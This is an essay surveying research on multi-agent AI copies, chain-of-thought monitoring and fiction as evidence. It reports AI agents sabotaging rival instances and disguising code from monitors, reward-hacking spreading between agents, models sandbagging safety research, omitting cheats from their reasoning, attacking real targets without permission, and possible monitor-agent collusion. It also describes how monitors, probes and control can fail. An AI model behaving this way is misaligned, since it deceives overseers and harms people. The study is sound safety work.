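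The proposal separates two things that the Borg combine, shared knowledge and a shared will. The separation is not complete, since learning how to do something can change what an agent tries to do. Soltoggio and colleagues worry that a harmful skill could spread before any human intervened, and that deleting some of the agents might not remove it. The proposed devices would also differ from current language models, whose weights stay fixed during use. Instances of those models influence each other mostly through their contexts, and most of the evidence on the four premises comes from this kind of influence.

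### Same weights, different goals

An AI's weights determine much of what each copy will try to do. All copies of an AI assistant have the same general habits, such as following instructions and refusing certain requests. But each copy gets its particular task from its context, and these tasks can conflict.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers told three instances of one Claude model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without mentioning the other instances. The instances soon concluded that someone was deliberately obstructing them. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly killed rival processes, and disguised malicious code as another agent's work. One instance planned to make its program report the wrong language so that a rival's monitoring software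 would leave it alone.

The outcome depended on the model. Anthropic ran 120 of these conflicts with each model. Most conflicts between instances of two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or did not end, while 98 per cent of those between instances of Mythos 5 ended in a truce. In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents agreed to a contest between the programming languages, and the instance working in Rust proposed tests that looked neutral but that it expected Rust to win.

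Patel could reply that the researchers created this conflict, and that a sensible firm would give all its copies one objective. But the firm would still have to divide that objective into separate jobs. A copy told to cut costs and a copy told to improve reliability will spend the same budget differently, even if both instructions serve the firm. Patel writes that such a firm would have no *principal-agent problem*, meaning that every worker would pursue only the firm's interest. Anthropic's instances, however, fought because each followed its instructions, not because any was disloyal.

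Another way to test for shared goals is to see whether an instance will help another when its own task gains nothing. People do not have to persuade their left hand to help their right. In May 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating internally found ways to coordinate a hack of another company. One agent's written reasoning included the line "Help peer, but our task doesn't benefit". It then found a reason to help anyway, since a peer with more time might discover a method they could all use. A colleague with a separate job might think the same way. A single line of reasoning is weak evidence, but it does not suggest that the agent regarded its peer's task as its own.

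Even agents that cooperate successfully may not share a goal. Anthropic placed between three and eight agents in a pricing game and told each to maximise its own profit. They had agreed on minimum prices by the third round when given a private channel, and still matched each other's prices to the penny without one. Human companies also form cartels to increase their own profits, without sharing a mind.

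### How much one copy can tell another

*Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* (2026) states that agents in every multi-agent system now in ordinary use exchange information as text, because text is the only form that all models can read. A short calculation shows why Patel and others hope for something better than text.

A *bit* is the information in the answer to one yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. Picking one item from *N* equally likely items conveys log₂ *N* bits. If a model's vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, one token therefore conveys at most

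log₂ 100,000 ≈ 16.6 bits

or about 17. To choose that token, the model first computes an internal state, which is a long list of numbers. If the list has 8,192 numbers and each takes up 16 bits, the state has room for

8,192 × 16 = 131,072 bits

A sender would have to write about 7,900 tokens, or roughly 6,000 English words, to match the capacity of that one state. Real text carries fewer than 17 bits per token because much of it is predictable. For example, the word "time" adds almost no information after "once upon a".

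But a state's capacity doesn't determine how much useful information it carries. The results of 131,072 coin tosses would fill the state completely and tell the receiver nothing about its task. *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026) points out that much of what a real state holds is also redundant. This redundancy is why researchers can hope to compress it.

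A model that receives another model's internal state must also be able to use it. *Draft-KV* (2026) examines whether the receiver's accuracy depends on which state it gets. Suppose a model answers questions better after receiving another model's state, but improves just as much when the state comes from an unrelated question. The improvement then comes from something about the connection other than the content of the message, perhaps the extra training.

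Latent communication usually works through the *key-value cache*, a store of numbers that a model builds as it reads and then uses to write each token. An agent that receives another's cache can continue almost as if it had read the other's text. *Agent Primitives* (2026) does this by joining one agent's cache to the next agent's instructions and renumbering the positions so that both fit into a single sequence. The method relies on the two agents having the same weights, so exact copies are the easiest case, as Patel assumed. *Augment the Cache, Replace the Activation* reports that attempts to reuse a cache in a different model have repeatedly failed without extra training.

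With training, passing caches between models has given promising results. *See What I See, Know What I Think* (2026) tested pairs of open-weight Qwen3 models on several tasks. When the receiver lacked the sender's context, passing caches beat both text and an earlier cache method in 33 of 36 combinations. In *Latent Cache Flow*, Rossi, Raghunath and Wu (2026) translated one model's cache for another with a 13-megabyte adapter, compared with 956 megabytes for the earlier method. In early experiments with models that had different contexts, their method raised the share of exactly correct answers by 23 per cent and was 8.5 times as fast as text.

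These experiments show that AIs are not limited to text when they share information, and better latent links would make Patel's second premise more plausible. But a cache, like a note, affects an instance only while it is in that instance's context. Lasting learning that reaches every copy requires changing the weights, which brings back the risk of catastrophic forgetting.

In a footnote to *What fully automated firms will look like*, Patel also questions the premise. AIs may do better to keep communicating in discrete tokens, though not necessarily words, because a narrow channel forces the sender to compress a lot of information into an insight. If so, a good message leaves most things out, and lossless transfer is the wrong goal.

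Agents also fail to share information that they could easily put into text. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a decision, such as whom to hire. The facts that all four knew favoured the wrong option, and each fact that favoured the right one was known to only one agent. After a discussion, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85 per cent of the time, and groups of the other models between 17 and 36 per cent. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. Groups went wrong because agents either didn't mention what only they knew or gave way to the apparent consensus, as members of human committees also do.

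### Whether sharing keeps copies alike

Two instances with the same weights begin to differ as soon as they read different things. To undo this completely, each would have to take in everything the others had read and written. Suppose 1,000 copies each write 1,000 tokens an hour. Every copy would have to read 999,000 tokens an hour to keep up, and together they would read nearly a billion. With *n* copies the total grows as *n*(*n* − 1), so doubling the number roughly quadruples the reading. Latent communication reduces the work of taking in each message, but the total still grows in the same way.

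A central hub reduces traffic because each copy reports only once, but the hub then has to summarise the reports, which leaves things out. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, call this the "coordination tax" and cite earlier work in which agents' understanding of their shared situation overlapped by only 34 per cent after ten interactions.

If copies could share everything, it is not clear what the firm would gain from having a team of them think about one question. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, give a short proof. Let *Y* be the right answer, *C* the full context and *M* the messages that agents produce from *C*. Write *I*(*Y*; *C*) for the information that *C* contains about *Y*. Then

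*I*(*Y*; *C*) ≥ *I*(*Y*; *M*)

because processing information can lose some of it but cannot add any about the answer. An ideal agent that sees all of *C* could always write the same messages itself and then use them just as the team would, so it can never do worse than the team. Real models are not ideal, and they often overlook things in a long context. A team that filters the material well can then come out ahead.

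Tran and Kiela also compared single agents with five kinds of team on questions that require several linked facts, giving each the same number of reasoning tokens. The single agent was the best or statistically tied with the best at every budget except the smallest. *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow* (2026) found that one model can play every role in a team of copies in turn, with equal or slightly better results at a much lower cost.

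Teams do better on other kinds of work. Kim and colleagues tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure. The best team outperformed a single agent by 80.8 per cent, on financial analysis that a coordinator could split into parts. The worst did 70.0 per cent worse than a single agent, on planning in which each step depends on the one before. Adding agents tended to lower performance once a single agent could already do more than about 45 per cent of the tasks. Agents that worked without checking each other multiplied errors 17-fold, while agents with a coordinator multiplied them about fourfold.

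*When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) likewise finds that efficiency does not rise steadily with the number of agents, and that a clear structure helps by limiting how much the agents have to communicate. Its title refers to Fred Brooks's 1975 book on software projects, in which he warned that adding programmers to a late project makes it later.

The most successful teams also seem to benefit from differences between their members. Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 software projects for security flaws while sharing a forum. With the model Mythos Preview, they found 266 flaws, while agents working separately found 21 with about a quarter as many tokens. This comparison overstates the team's advantage, because roughly half of its finds were in places where the separate agents had not been told to look. In the areas that both searched, the two methods seemed about equally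 efficient, but only 12 flaws appeared on both lists. The team's agents had become less alike while sharing the forum, as they built their own tools and specialised in particular kinds of flaw.

The best reply on Patel's side comes from the short story: the firm could let its copies diverge during the day, then train one model on everything they had learned and replace them all with copies of it. The copies would be alike again without each having to read everything. But whoever or whatever chose the training data would have enormous influence, which is how the story's narrator came to take more risks than any of its parts wanted.

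### Alike without being joined

Copies of an AI can behave alike without communicating. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 30 agents started work on a computer game at the same moment, and 18 of them gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents called their first story "The Cartographer's Last Commission". When agents had to share a computer system with limited capacity and couldn't coordinate, they all constantly sent requests to run their jobs. In one run, they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

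Different companies' models can be alike in this way too. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Liwei Jiang and colleagues gave open-ended requests to many language models. When they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, most of the answers compared it to a river, and a smaller group compared it to a weaver. The title is misleading, because these models had different weights and were not connected to each other, though they had learned from similar text and been through similar training.

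A researcher can test whether instances share a mind or are merely alike by giving one of them new information and seeing whether the others act on it. The ship *Justice of Toren* would pass this test, because the whole ship hears what an officer says to one of its bodies. Instances of a chatbot fail it, however similar their prose is, because they do not share contexts.

The similarity between copies still matters for safety, because thousands of them may make the same mistake on the same day. A firm staffed by copies could therefore fail all at once, even if the copies never acted as one agent.

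### How cheating spreads between agents

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) is the most thorough study of how agents affect each other. It reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, each a separate session of one of six leading models. About four-fifths of the agents ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna.

Every agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would fail. Agents had instructions not to write code aimed at particular tests, and to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent failed the test or reported it, while a cheating agent made its code produce whatever answer was needed to pass.

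When agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. In teams that kept a shared record of submissions, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, while the record was empty. Vaid traced the increase to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code that passed the visible tests would count as accepted. Lone agents given that sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, and team members not given it cheated in 4 of 68.

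When the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94 per cent of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. Rejecting cheats did not always stop agents from copying them. In one experiment, another instance of the same model reviewed submissions and approved only 1 cheat out of 172, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat in the record still copied it.

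Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents. Each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, with no label to show whether it had passed. Vaid planted one cheater and 64 honest agents in each network. Over the next rounds, the share of the other agents who cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, against 2 per cent of agents with none. When the honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, cheating reached only 12 per cent.

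When one act of cheating in a network leads to hundreds, the spread fits social contagion better than a single mind changing its policy, though the two may look alike from outside. Cheating passed from neighbour to neighbour over several rounds, and most agents with no cheating neighbour never took it up. If the 256 agents had been one mind, all of them would have had the planted agent's trick from the start. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

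Other experiments in the study support this reading. After seeing a cheat accepted, agents cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation 70 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent for agents who had seen an empty record. When a fresh instance took over with only the first one's notes, the rates were 39 and 32 per cent, so the habit depended on the conversation and mostly disappeared when the instance was replaced. Agents also copied a cheat more often when the record presented it as a teammate's work (84 of 84 cases) than when it presented the same code as their own earlier attempt (72 of 84), which is hard to explain if agents treat their teammates as themselves.

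If connection comes in degrees, as Schwitzgebel and Nelson say, contagion and a shared mind may not be sharply different. But reading six neighbours' code once a round is a very weak connection, much weaker than the links between the robots in Schwitzgebel and Nelson's examples.

Cheating spreads more easily among copies with the same weights, because whatever persuades one will probably persuade the next, and a team of copies may include none that refuses. Fields of genetically identical plants are vulnerable to disease for the same reason. A mixed team might be safer. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 of its cases, even when it could see a cheat that had been accepted. But Vaid also cites a study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so no company's models reliably resist copying cheats.

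Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports a less controlled case from Google DeepMind. A hundred agents were working on 71 open mathematical problems when one found a flaw in the system that scored their answers. The trick spread through a shared library and later through direct messages. Some agents hesitated, then adopted it because they were competing with agents that already had. Others denounced it without human prompting. The hesitant agents were reacting to rivals, which they could only do if they had separate scores to protect, so their behavior was different from one mind having second thoughts.

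### Which AI would be the one agent?

The fourth premise assumes that it is clear what the group's members are. Jan Kulveit questions this in *The Pando Problem*, which takes its name from a grove of about 47,000 genetically identical aspens in Utah that grow from a single root system. Someone can cut down one trunk without felling the rest, so each trunk is an individual in one sense, while in another sense the whole grove is. Kulveit lists several things that might likewise count as one AI:

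- **A conversation.** This is the counterpart that a user talks to, and it may last only minutes.
- **A model.** All instances with the same weights count as one.
- **A model family.** Successive versions count as one if they keep the same name and a similar character.
- **A character.** The same weights can produce a helpful persona and a devious one, and developers could probably train different weights to produce nearly the same persona.
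- **All of them.** Models from different companies, trained in similar ways on similar text, might act like a loosely coordinated superorganism.

A human body normally has one memory and one set of aims, so people seldom need to say whether they mean the body, the memory or the aims when they talk about a person. People who argue that many copies of an AI would act as one mind switch between these meanings without saying so. They show that the copies run the same model, then conclude that copies in different conversations will act together.

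Kulveit also makes an argument that may be the best defence of the fourth premise, because it does not rely on the second or third. Copies might act together without exchanging anything. If an AI expects a similar AI to decide as it does, it can treat its own choice as evidence of the other's. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, it could then reason that if it cooperates, its copy probably will too, and that both will do better than if both defect. An army of copies could coordinate this way across any distance, with no signal to delay or intercept.

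So far, copies of an AI do not seem to reliably act as one mind. When Anthropic's agents played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, they all arrived at the same strategy, then defected at the same time and ruined their scores. They were alike enough for each to expect the others to choose as it did, and they could even talk to each other, but they didn't use this to cooperate. Later models may, especially if they are trained on arguments like Kulveit's.

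To show why this would matter, Kulveit suggests holding a toothpick in each hand and making the hands fence. It is hard to make this a real fight, because whatever controls the right hand knows too much about what the left is going to do. Some AI safety plans have one AI check another's work, and they would fail if the two AIs were like a pair of hands. In Vaid's experiment, at least, they were not, since the reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats even though it had the same weights as the agents that wrote them.

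## Whether an AI's thoughts are open to inspection

Vaid's reviewer judged other agents by the code they submitted. A reviewer that could also follow their thinking might catch more, and reading their chains of thought seems to be a way to do this while they are still working.

A model that writes out its reasoning resembles a Trisolaran, whose thoughts are visible to others. In *The Paradox of Wall-Facers and Transparent Minds in the LLM Era*, Ou (2026) suggests that people who let language models think for them may stop reflecting on their own thinking and end up like the Trisolarans, with transparent thoughts and explosive technological growth. The rest of the post, which Ou discloses was written by a language model, applies the comparison to AI. It predicts that AI systems may learn to be opaque to their users, "much as Trisolarans learned to conceal", but the evidence it cites is research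 on how well models judge their own confidence, which has little to do with concealment.

Ou's own suggestion would also produce something different from Trisolaris, where openness is mutual. If someone does all their thinking in a chatbot, the company that runs it can read their thoughts, but their neighbours can't, and they can't read the company's thoughts in return. Wu speculates that some kind of AI technology could help a whole society evolve the Trisolarans' mutual openness.

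The AI researcher Owain Evans makes a more careful claim in the slides for *Lecture 3* (2025): "We can read some thoughts of an alien intelligence in English!" How many of its thoughts we can read depends on whether the text contains all of its thinking, whether that thinking produced the answer, who can read the text, and whether training can change it.

### Thinking that stays off the page

In the prologue to *The Dark Forest*, a Trisolaran cannot think without displaying the thought, whereas most of a language model's computation never becomes text. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) gives two reasons to hope that the important part will appear in text anyway.

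One reason is necessity. In the usual design, called a Transformer, a model produces each token by passing information forward through a fixed stack of layers. A result from the last layer can get back to the first only as a written token. Suppose, to simplify, that a model has 100 layers and each can carry out one step of reasoning. A problem with 1,000 steps, each depending on the one before, then takes at least

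1,000 / 100 = 10

passes through the stack, with a written token between each pass and the next. Long plans therefore have to go through the text. Korbak and colleagues think it likely that many of the worst things an AI could do, such as secretly copying itself out of a company's control, need long plans.

The calculation also shows that this guarantees little, because ten passes need only nine tokens between them, far too few to explain a plan to a human reader. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that a model could give its tokens meanings that nobody else can decode, but they expect readable text because models first learn from human writing and tend to keep using language as people do.

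Another reason given for thinking an AI's thoughts can be inspected is that models often write down things they don't need to, including remarks like "Let's hack" before they break a rule. Monitoring software can detect these remarks, but models could stop making them.

Both reasons have weakened since 2025. According to Understanding AI's *OpenAI's ironic credibility problem* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra sends information from later layers back to earlier ones before it writes a token. In the example above, running the stack twice per token would cut the passes from ten to five. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) notes that OpenAI has not categorically confirmed the design. Pachocki has said that the depth of Astra's computation is within a factor of two of GPT-4's. But in an independent test cited by Understanding AI, Astra's odds of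 solving a reasoning task without writing out its reasoning were 8.6 times those of the next best model.

The design is one cause, and training is another. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that the better a model predicts text after its initial training, the more it can do later without writing its reasoning down. That training is meant to make models predict text well, so developers will find this trend hard to avoid. The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before release, also reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

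Models can also leave things out of their written reasoning, whereas Trisolarans cannot hide their thoughts. When AISI ran five leading models through 475 tests each, all five sometimes cheated, and they often did not mention it in their reasoning (Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026)). AISI does not think the models were trying to deceive anyone.

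It can be hard to tell a hidden thought from one that never occurred. OpenAI found that Astra completed about 10 per cent of the graded items in coding tasks presented as safety research, compared with 16 per cent when the same kind of work had a different label. In most of the sessions where staff first noticed the problem, the model's written reasoning contained no obvious decision to do badly. In *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, the newsletter writer thezvi quotes the researcher Marcus Williams, who thinks the simplest explanation is that the model finds such tasks dubious but does not want to refuse them. If he is right, the reasoning may show no plan to do badly because the model never made one.

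### Reasons that may not be the real ones

A Trisolaran's display is the thought itself, so the two cannot differ. A model's written reasoning affects its answer because it becomes part of the context the model uses to write the rest. But the reasoning could still be a justification for something the model was going to do anyway. Korbak and colleagues suggest checking this by altering the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes.

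AISI did something similar with evidence to find out why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attacked outside targets without permission during a test. According to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026), researchers repeatedly edited the model's summary of its progress to say that the target was a real person unconnected with the test. The model attacked just as often, justifying this by wrongly concluding that the target was simulated. It never mistook a simulated target for a real one. If the written argument had been driving the decision, the new evidence should have changed it. More probably, the model was already inclined to attack and found an argument to fit, as Leckie's split-brain patient does with the teaspoon.

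Such text can still help with monitoring, which depends more on clues than on a complete explanation. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) cites tests by METR, an independent evaluator, in which access to a model's reasoning raised the average share of misbehaviour caught from 52 to 80 per cent. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a study of several leading models, also found that reading the reasoning works better than watching actions alone, and that longer reasoning usually reveals more. Astra's shorter reasoning is therefore a loss for monitoring, even when it is sincere.

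### Who can read the reasoning

Any Trisolaran can read the thoughts of any other who is close enough, but most people who use an AI model never see its actual chain of thought. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports that OpenAI gives customers summaries, and that some of Anthropic's models, including Fable and Mythos, leave the reasoning out by default. Davies and Bearman mention two of the companies' reasons, that competitors could train their own models on the text and that it sometimes contains dangerous information. Korbak and colleagues add that publishing the text might push companies to train models to write reasoning that looks respectable.

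Those who read an AI's reasoning are therefore mostly inside the company, and many are not human. AISI describes it as typical for one leading AI model to monitor another by reviewing its actions and reasoning. The openness is not mutual, because the monitored model does not read the monitor's reasoning and neither can read the thoughts of the staff who set them up.

Outsiders mostly have to rely on what companies report about how readable their models are. Davies and Bearman identify five things that have to hold for this kind of monitoring to work:

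- The model needs written reasoning to do hard tasks.
- The reasoning is in language that people can follow.
- It matches what the model actually computed.
- The monitor notices harmful behaviour when the text reveals it.
- Reading the text catches more than watching actions would.

They found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had each published measurements for some of these but not all. Trisolaran biology meets the first three. The fourth can fail even on Trisolaris, because armies there can be disguised.

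### How training changes the display

The Trisolarans learn to deceive humans, but their brains give off thoughts in the same way throughout the novels. Each time developers train an AI model, however, they can change how it writes its reasoning, often without meaning to.

Evans describes a dilemma. If developers reward a model only for correct answers, nothing keeps its reasoning readable. His slides quote an OpenAI model that repeats "disclaim" and "overshadow" until the sentences make no sense, and that calls human overseers "watchers". If developers reward reasoning that reads well, the model may learn to write pleasant text that omits its bad intentions.

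Google DeepMind found evidence for the second danger in a small training run, not part of any product, in which the visible reasoning affected the reward. Cheng (2026) quotes the results in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. At the start, the model's reasoning failed to mention 11.2 per cent of its *reward hacks*, which are tricks that earn the reward without doing the task properly. By the end, it failed to mention 36.4 per cent, and signs of hacking in the model's solutions had become 26 per cent more common. In a comparable run where the reasoning did not affect the reward, the model kept mentioning hacks about as often as before.

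Models have also become better at controlling their written reasoning. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at following instructions about how to reason, and welcomed this because a model that cannot shape its reasoning probably cannot disguise it. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it ‘thinks’* (2026) later reported that, in reasoning of about 1,000 tokens, GPT-5.5 followed such instructions in 1.7 per cent of cases, GPT-5.6 Sol in 16.1 per cent and GPT-6 Astra in 60.9 per cent.

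Control has not risen steadily from one model to the next. Cheng notes that Google's older Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control than any current model, which nobody knew at its release because the test did not yet exist. Control is also not the same as deceit. The magazine Inc. Russia, summarising OpenAI's study, notes that in some tests the models with more control were no better at getting past monitors.

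OpenAI accepts that control and the ability to reason without writing are imperfect measures, but concludes from them that models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent. AISI's study, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), finds that many of the properties monitors rely on are weakening, "some faster than we anticipated".

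Training can also make a model's reasoning more revealing. Bakker and Anwar (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, reward a model when its reasoning *R* is informative about its output *Y*, which means raising the mutual information *I*(*Y*; *R*). No monitor takes part, so the model does not learn to satisfy one. The method helped all three models they tried it on, whose reasoning had become less revealing. But a text can predict an answer without recording how the model reached it, so this does not fully solve the problem of invented reasons.

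### What to do with a bad thought

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that nobody should build superhuman AI, doubt that even excellent mind-reading would be enough. In *Why not just read the AI's thoughts?*, part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they ask what developers would do after catching a dangerous thought. Training the model until such thoughts are no longer detected would probably teach it to hide them. If another AI did the reading, a weak one would miss things, and one strong enough to understand the thoughts might itself be dangerous.

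The companion essay, *But some AIs partly think in English — doesn’t that help?*, acknowledges that readable reasoning helps people see warning signs. But an AI might never think the word "lie". It could decide to do whatever scores highest on some measure, in a situation where lying scores highest. Someone who could read that entire thought would still have to work out that it implied lying.

Developers can respond to an alarm by stopping a model instead of training it further. In September 2026, a configuration error let an OpenAI model reach the live internet during a training run. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* (2026) reports that monitoring software flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began looking into it three minutes later. But stopping a model is much easier than repairing it, and Yudkowsky and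 Soares are right that an alarm does not show anyone how to change what a model wants.

### Reading the numbers

*Interpretability* research tries to read a model's internal states directly. This is closer to what a Trisolaran does, because it does not depend on what the model chooses to write. One common tool is a *probe*. Researchers record the model's internal state, a list of numbers *h*, in many situations where they already know whether it is, say, breaking a rule. They then find a list of weights *w* and a constant *b* for which the score

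*w* · *h* + *b*

is high in the rule-breaking cases and low in the others. Software can afterwards calculate the score while the model works and raise an alarm when it is high.

In 2025, Korbak and colleagues thought interpretability needed further breakthroughs before it could reliably oversee AI agents. Interpretability probes are now the first layer of OpenAI's monitoring, according to Business Today. In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let researchers from Goodfire, an interpretability company, study the internals of its models, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. But Understanding AI judged in October that the field had produced few practical methods for supervising models, and AISI says that no other method can yet fully replace visible reasoning.

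Each probe detects one thing that a researcher chose to look for, whereas Trisolarans learn what their neighbours are thinking without having to guess the subject first. Probes also face the objection that Yudkowsky and Soares raise about written reasoning. Training a model to keep a probe's score low might only teach it to represent the same plan differently.

Pachocki wants AI companies to agree not to cross certain limits until they can better understand and monitor AI, for example by finding a successor to chain-of-thought monitors (Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, 2026). He would base the limits partly on how well a model predicts text, the same ability that lets models do without written reasoning.

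### AIs that read each other better than people can

Fiction rarely shows artificial minds that can read each other but that humans cannot read. Liu comes close, because Trisolarans read one another's thoughts while people on Earth receive only text from them, but his plots depend mostly on what the humans are hiding.

Some experiments suggest how such a gap could arise. Evans's research group had a model with a preference for owls write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists developed the same preference, though a person reading the lists would see only numbers. A malicious model passed on its malice in the same way, even after researchers had filtered its lists. This shows that text can carry something to an AI that people miss, but it is not mind-reading, because the second model changed through training and did not interpret a message. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought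 Monitorability* (2025) raises the possibility that AI monitors could understand reasoning that humans find unintelligible. Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) warns that latent communication between agents could quickly make them much harder to follow, and asks companies to disclose whether they use it.

If AIs became open mainly to each other, one lesson of the Trisolaran stories would still apply, which is that a perfectly readable mind can intend harm. Mutual reading would also make cooperation possible between an AI monitor and the agent it watched, as in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because each might see that the other would keep quiet in return. People, like Ada, would face promises they could not check.

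Openness would not prevent conspiracies among AIs that could read each other's thoughts but whose thoughts humans could not read. A Trisolaran plotter has to fear that anyone nearby will notice the plot, whereas AIs with a common aim could recognise each other at once and stay unreadable to the people they were plotting against. These AIs would also know about deception, unlike the Trisolarans who meet Mike Evans, because language models learn from human writing. That writing contains many lies, as well as stories about deception such as Little Red Riding Hood, which confuses the Trisolarans when Evans tells it to them.

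The Wallfacers' defence would only partly work for people who oversee AI. No AI can read a plan that stays in someone's head, but they have to write their methods down to share them, and later models may learn from what they publish.

People could also use an AI to translate reasoning they cannot follow themselves, and they could test the translator to some extent. Redwood Research describes tests in which researchers plant a known fault in a model and see whether an auditor can find and explain it. The translator could act as the auditor. Passing would show that it could read the other model, but it might still be dishonest about a fault nobody had planted, especially if it could tell when it was being tested.

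## Whether fiction is evidence about AI

Ou compared language models with Trisolarans, and Soltoggio and colleagues mentioned the Borg when they proposed a network of learning devices. Comparisons like these can help explain an idea, but people can also use them in place of a reason to believe it. In a 2007 essay, Eliezer Yudkowsky called this mistake generalising from *fictional evidence*, which means using events invented for a story as grounds for a belief about the real world.

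### The argument against fictional evidence

Yudkowsky's essay is informal, but its main argument goes roughly like this:

1. Authors invent the events in their stories, so those events are not observations of anything.
2. Authors choose events because they make a good story, not because they are likely.
3. A familiar story affects where people start thinking, even when they know that none of it happened.
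4. So a belief that rests on a story has little support, and the person who holds it may not notice.

Yudkowsky admits to having treated fiction as evidence himself. During a discussion of whether brain-computer links would make people much more intelligent, someone mentioned Tunç Blumenthal, the most advanced traveller in Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime*, who doesn't seem especially powerful. Yudkowsky replied indignantly that Blumenthal had lost most of his hardware. Then he realised that Blumenthal was only a character, and that Vinge's decision to write him that way might have had nothing to do with what Vinge expected to happen.

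The rule for updating beliefs on evidence gives "little support" a more exact meaning. An observation supports a claim only if it is more likely when the claim is true than when it is false:

odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of the observation if the claim is true) / (chance if it is false)

Suppose someone treats a film in which the hive has a queen as evidence that real collective AIs would depend on a central hub. If film-makers would include a queen 70 per cent of the time whatever real AIs are like, the likelihood ratio is 70/70, or 1, and the odds stay the same. A writer who knew a lot about computer networks might include a queen 75 per cent of the time if hubs were the normal design and 60 per cent of the time if they were not. The ratio of 1.25 would raise a 50 per cent belief to about 56 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a story could be weak evidence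 about AI.

Authors also have to decide what happens in a story, while a forecaster can give odds or say "I don't know". Yudkowsky parodies the idea of giving odds in fiction with a hero whose weapon is a titanium sword with 30 per cent probability and an iron crowbar with 20 per cent.

Yudkowsky thinks fiction can influence even people who know it isn't real. He points out that viewers of the *Terminator* films did not hide in fallout shelters on 29 August 1997, the day the films' nuclear war begins. Yet when he raised the subject of very intelligent AI, people asked whether that hadn't led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as if the film described a real case. He thinks the Borg have a similar effect. People who hear about brain-computer links imagine cold figures in black who walk heavily, and they ask whether the future will contain Borg instead of asking how anyone knows that linking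 minds by computer makes people less kind. The experiments on false facts in stories make such an effect plausible, although they did not test expectations about machines.

Yudkowsky's deepest worry is that the stories people remember keep them from imagining other possibilities. Journalists used to ask him whether the future would be more like the films *2001* or *A.I.*, and either answer would have left out futures that no film had shown.

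### Dramatic stories and detailed ones

In *Existential Risks*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls the preference for drama *good-story bias*. He suggests that films rarely show humanity suddenly going extinct, with no warning and nothing to replace it, because this would not be much fun to watch. Yet it may be much more probable than a war in which heroes defeat an army of robots. If films and novels shape people's sense of what is realistic, people will overrate the plots they have seen many times and dismiss dull ones as far-fetched. Bostrom advises believing somewhat less in dramatic hypotheses and somewhat more in boring ones. A boring hypothesis about collective AI might be that ten thousand copies of a model make the same accounting error.

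Bostrom says which way to adjust our estimates but not by how much, and some dramatic things do happen. There is also a bias the other way. Yudkowsky (2008) describes how people who have known only small floods treat them as the worst that can happen and build on the flood plain. Nobody has lived through human extinction, so people may underestimate the risk. A frightening film might partly correct this, but the two errors would cancel out only by luck.

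Detail is a separate problem. Suppose a story about the future contains ten details, each 80 per cent likely and independent of the others. The chance that all ten are true is

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.107

or about 11 per cent. A reader who checked the details one at a time would have found each of them believable, and the whole story would still probably be wrong somewhere. With twenty details, the chance falls to about 1 per cent. Yet each added detail makes the story more vivid, which can make it seem more likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off relations the next year. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break. The second group gave the higher probability, although a break with an invasion cannot be more likely than a break.

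The details of a well-made story are rarely independent, because each helps to explain the others. If the first of ten details is 80 per cent likely and makes each of the others 95 per cent likely, the whole story has about a 50 per cent chance of being true. But no story can be more probable than its least probable detail. Readers can protect themselves by asking which details a lesson depends on. For example, no lesson about collectives from the Borg depends on what the drones wear.

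### Heffernan's charge against the AI debate

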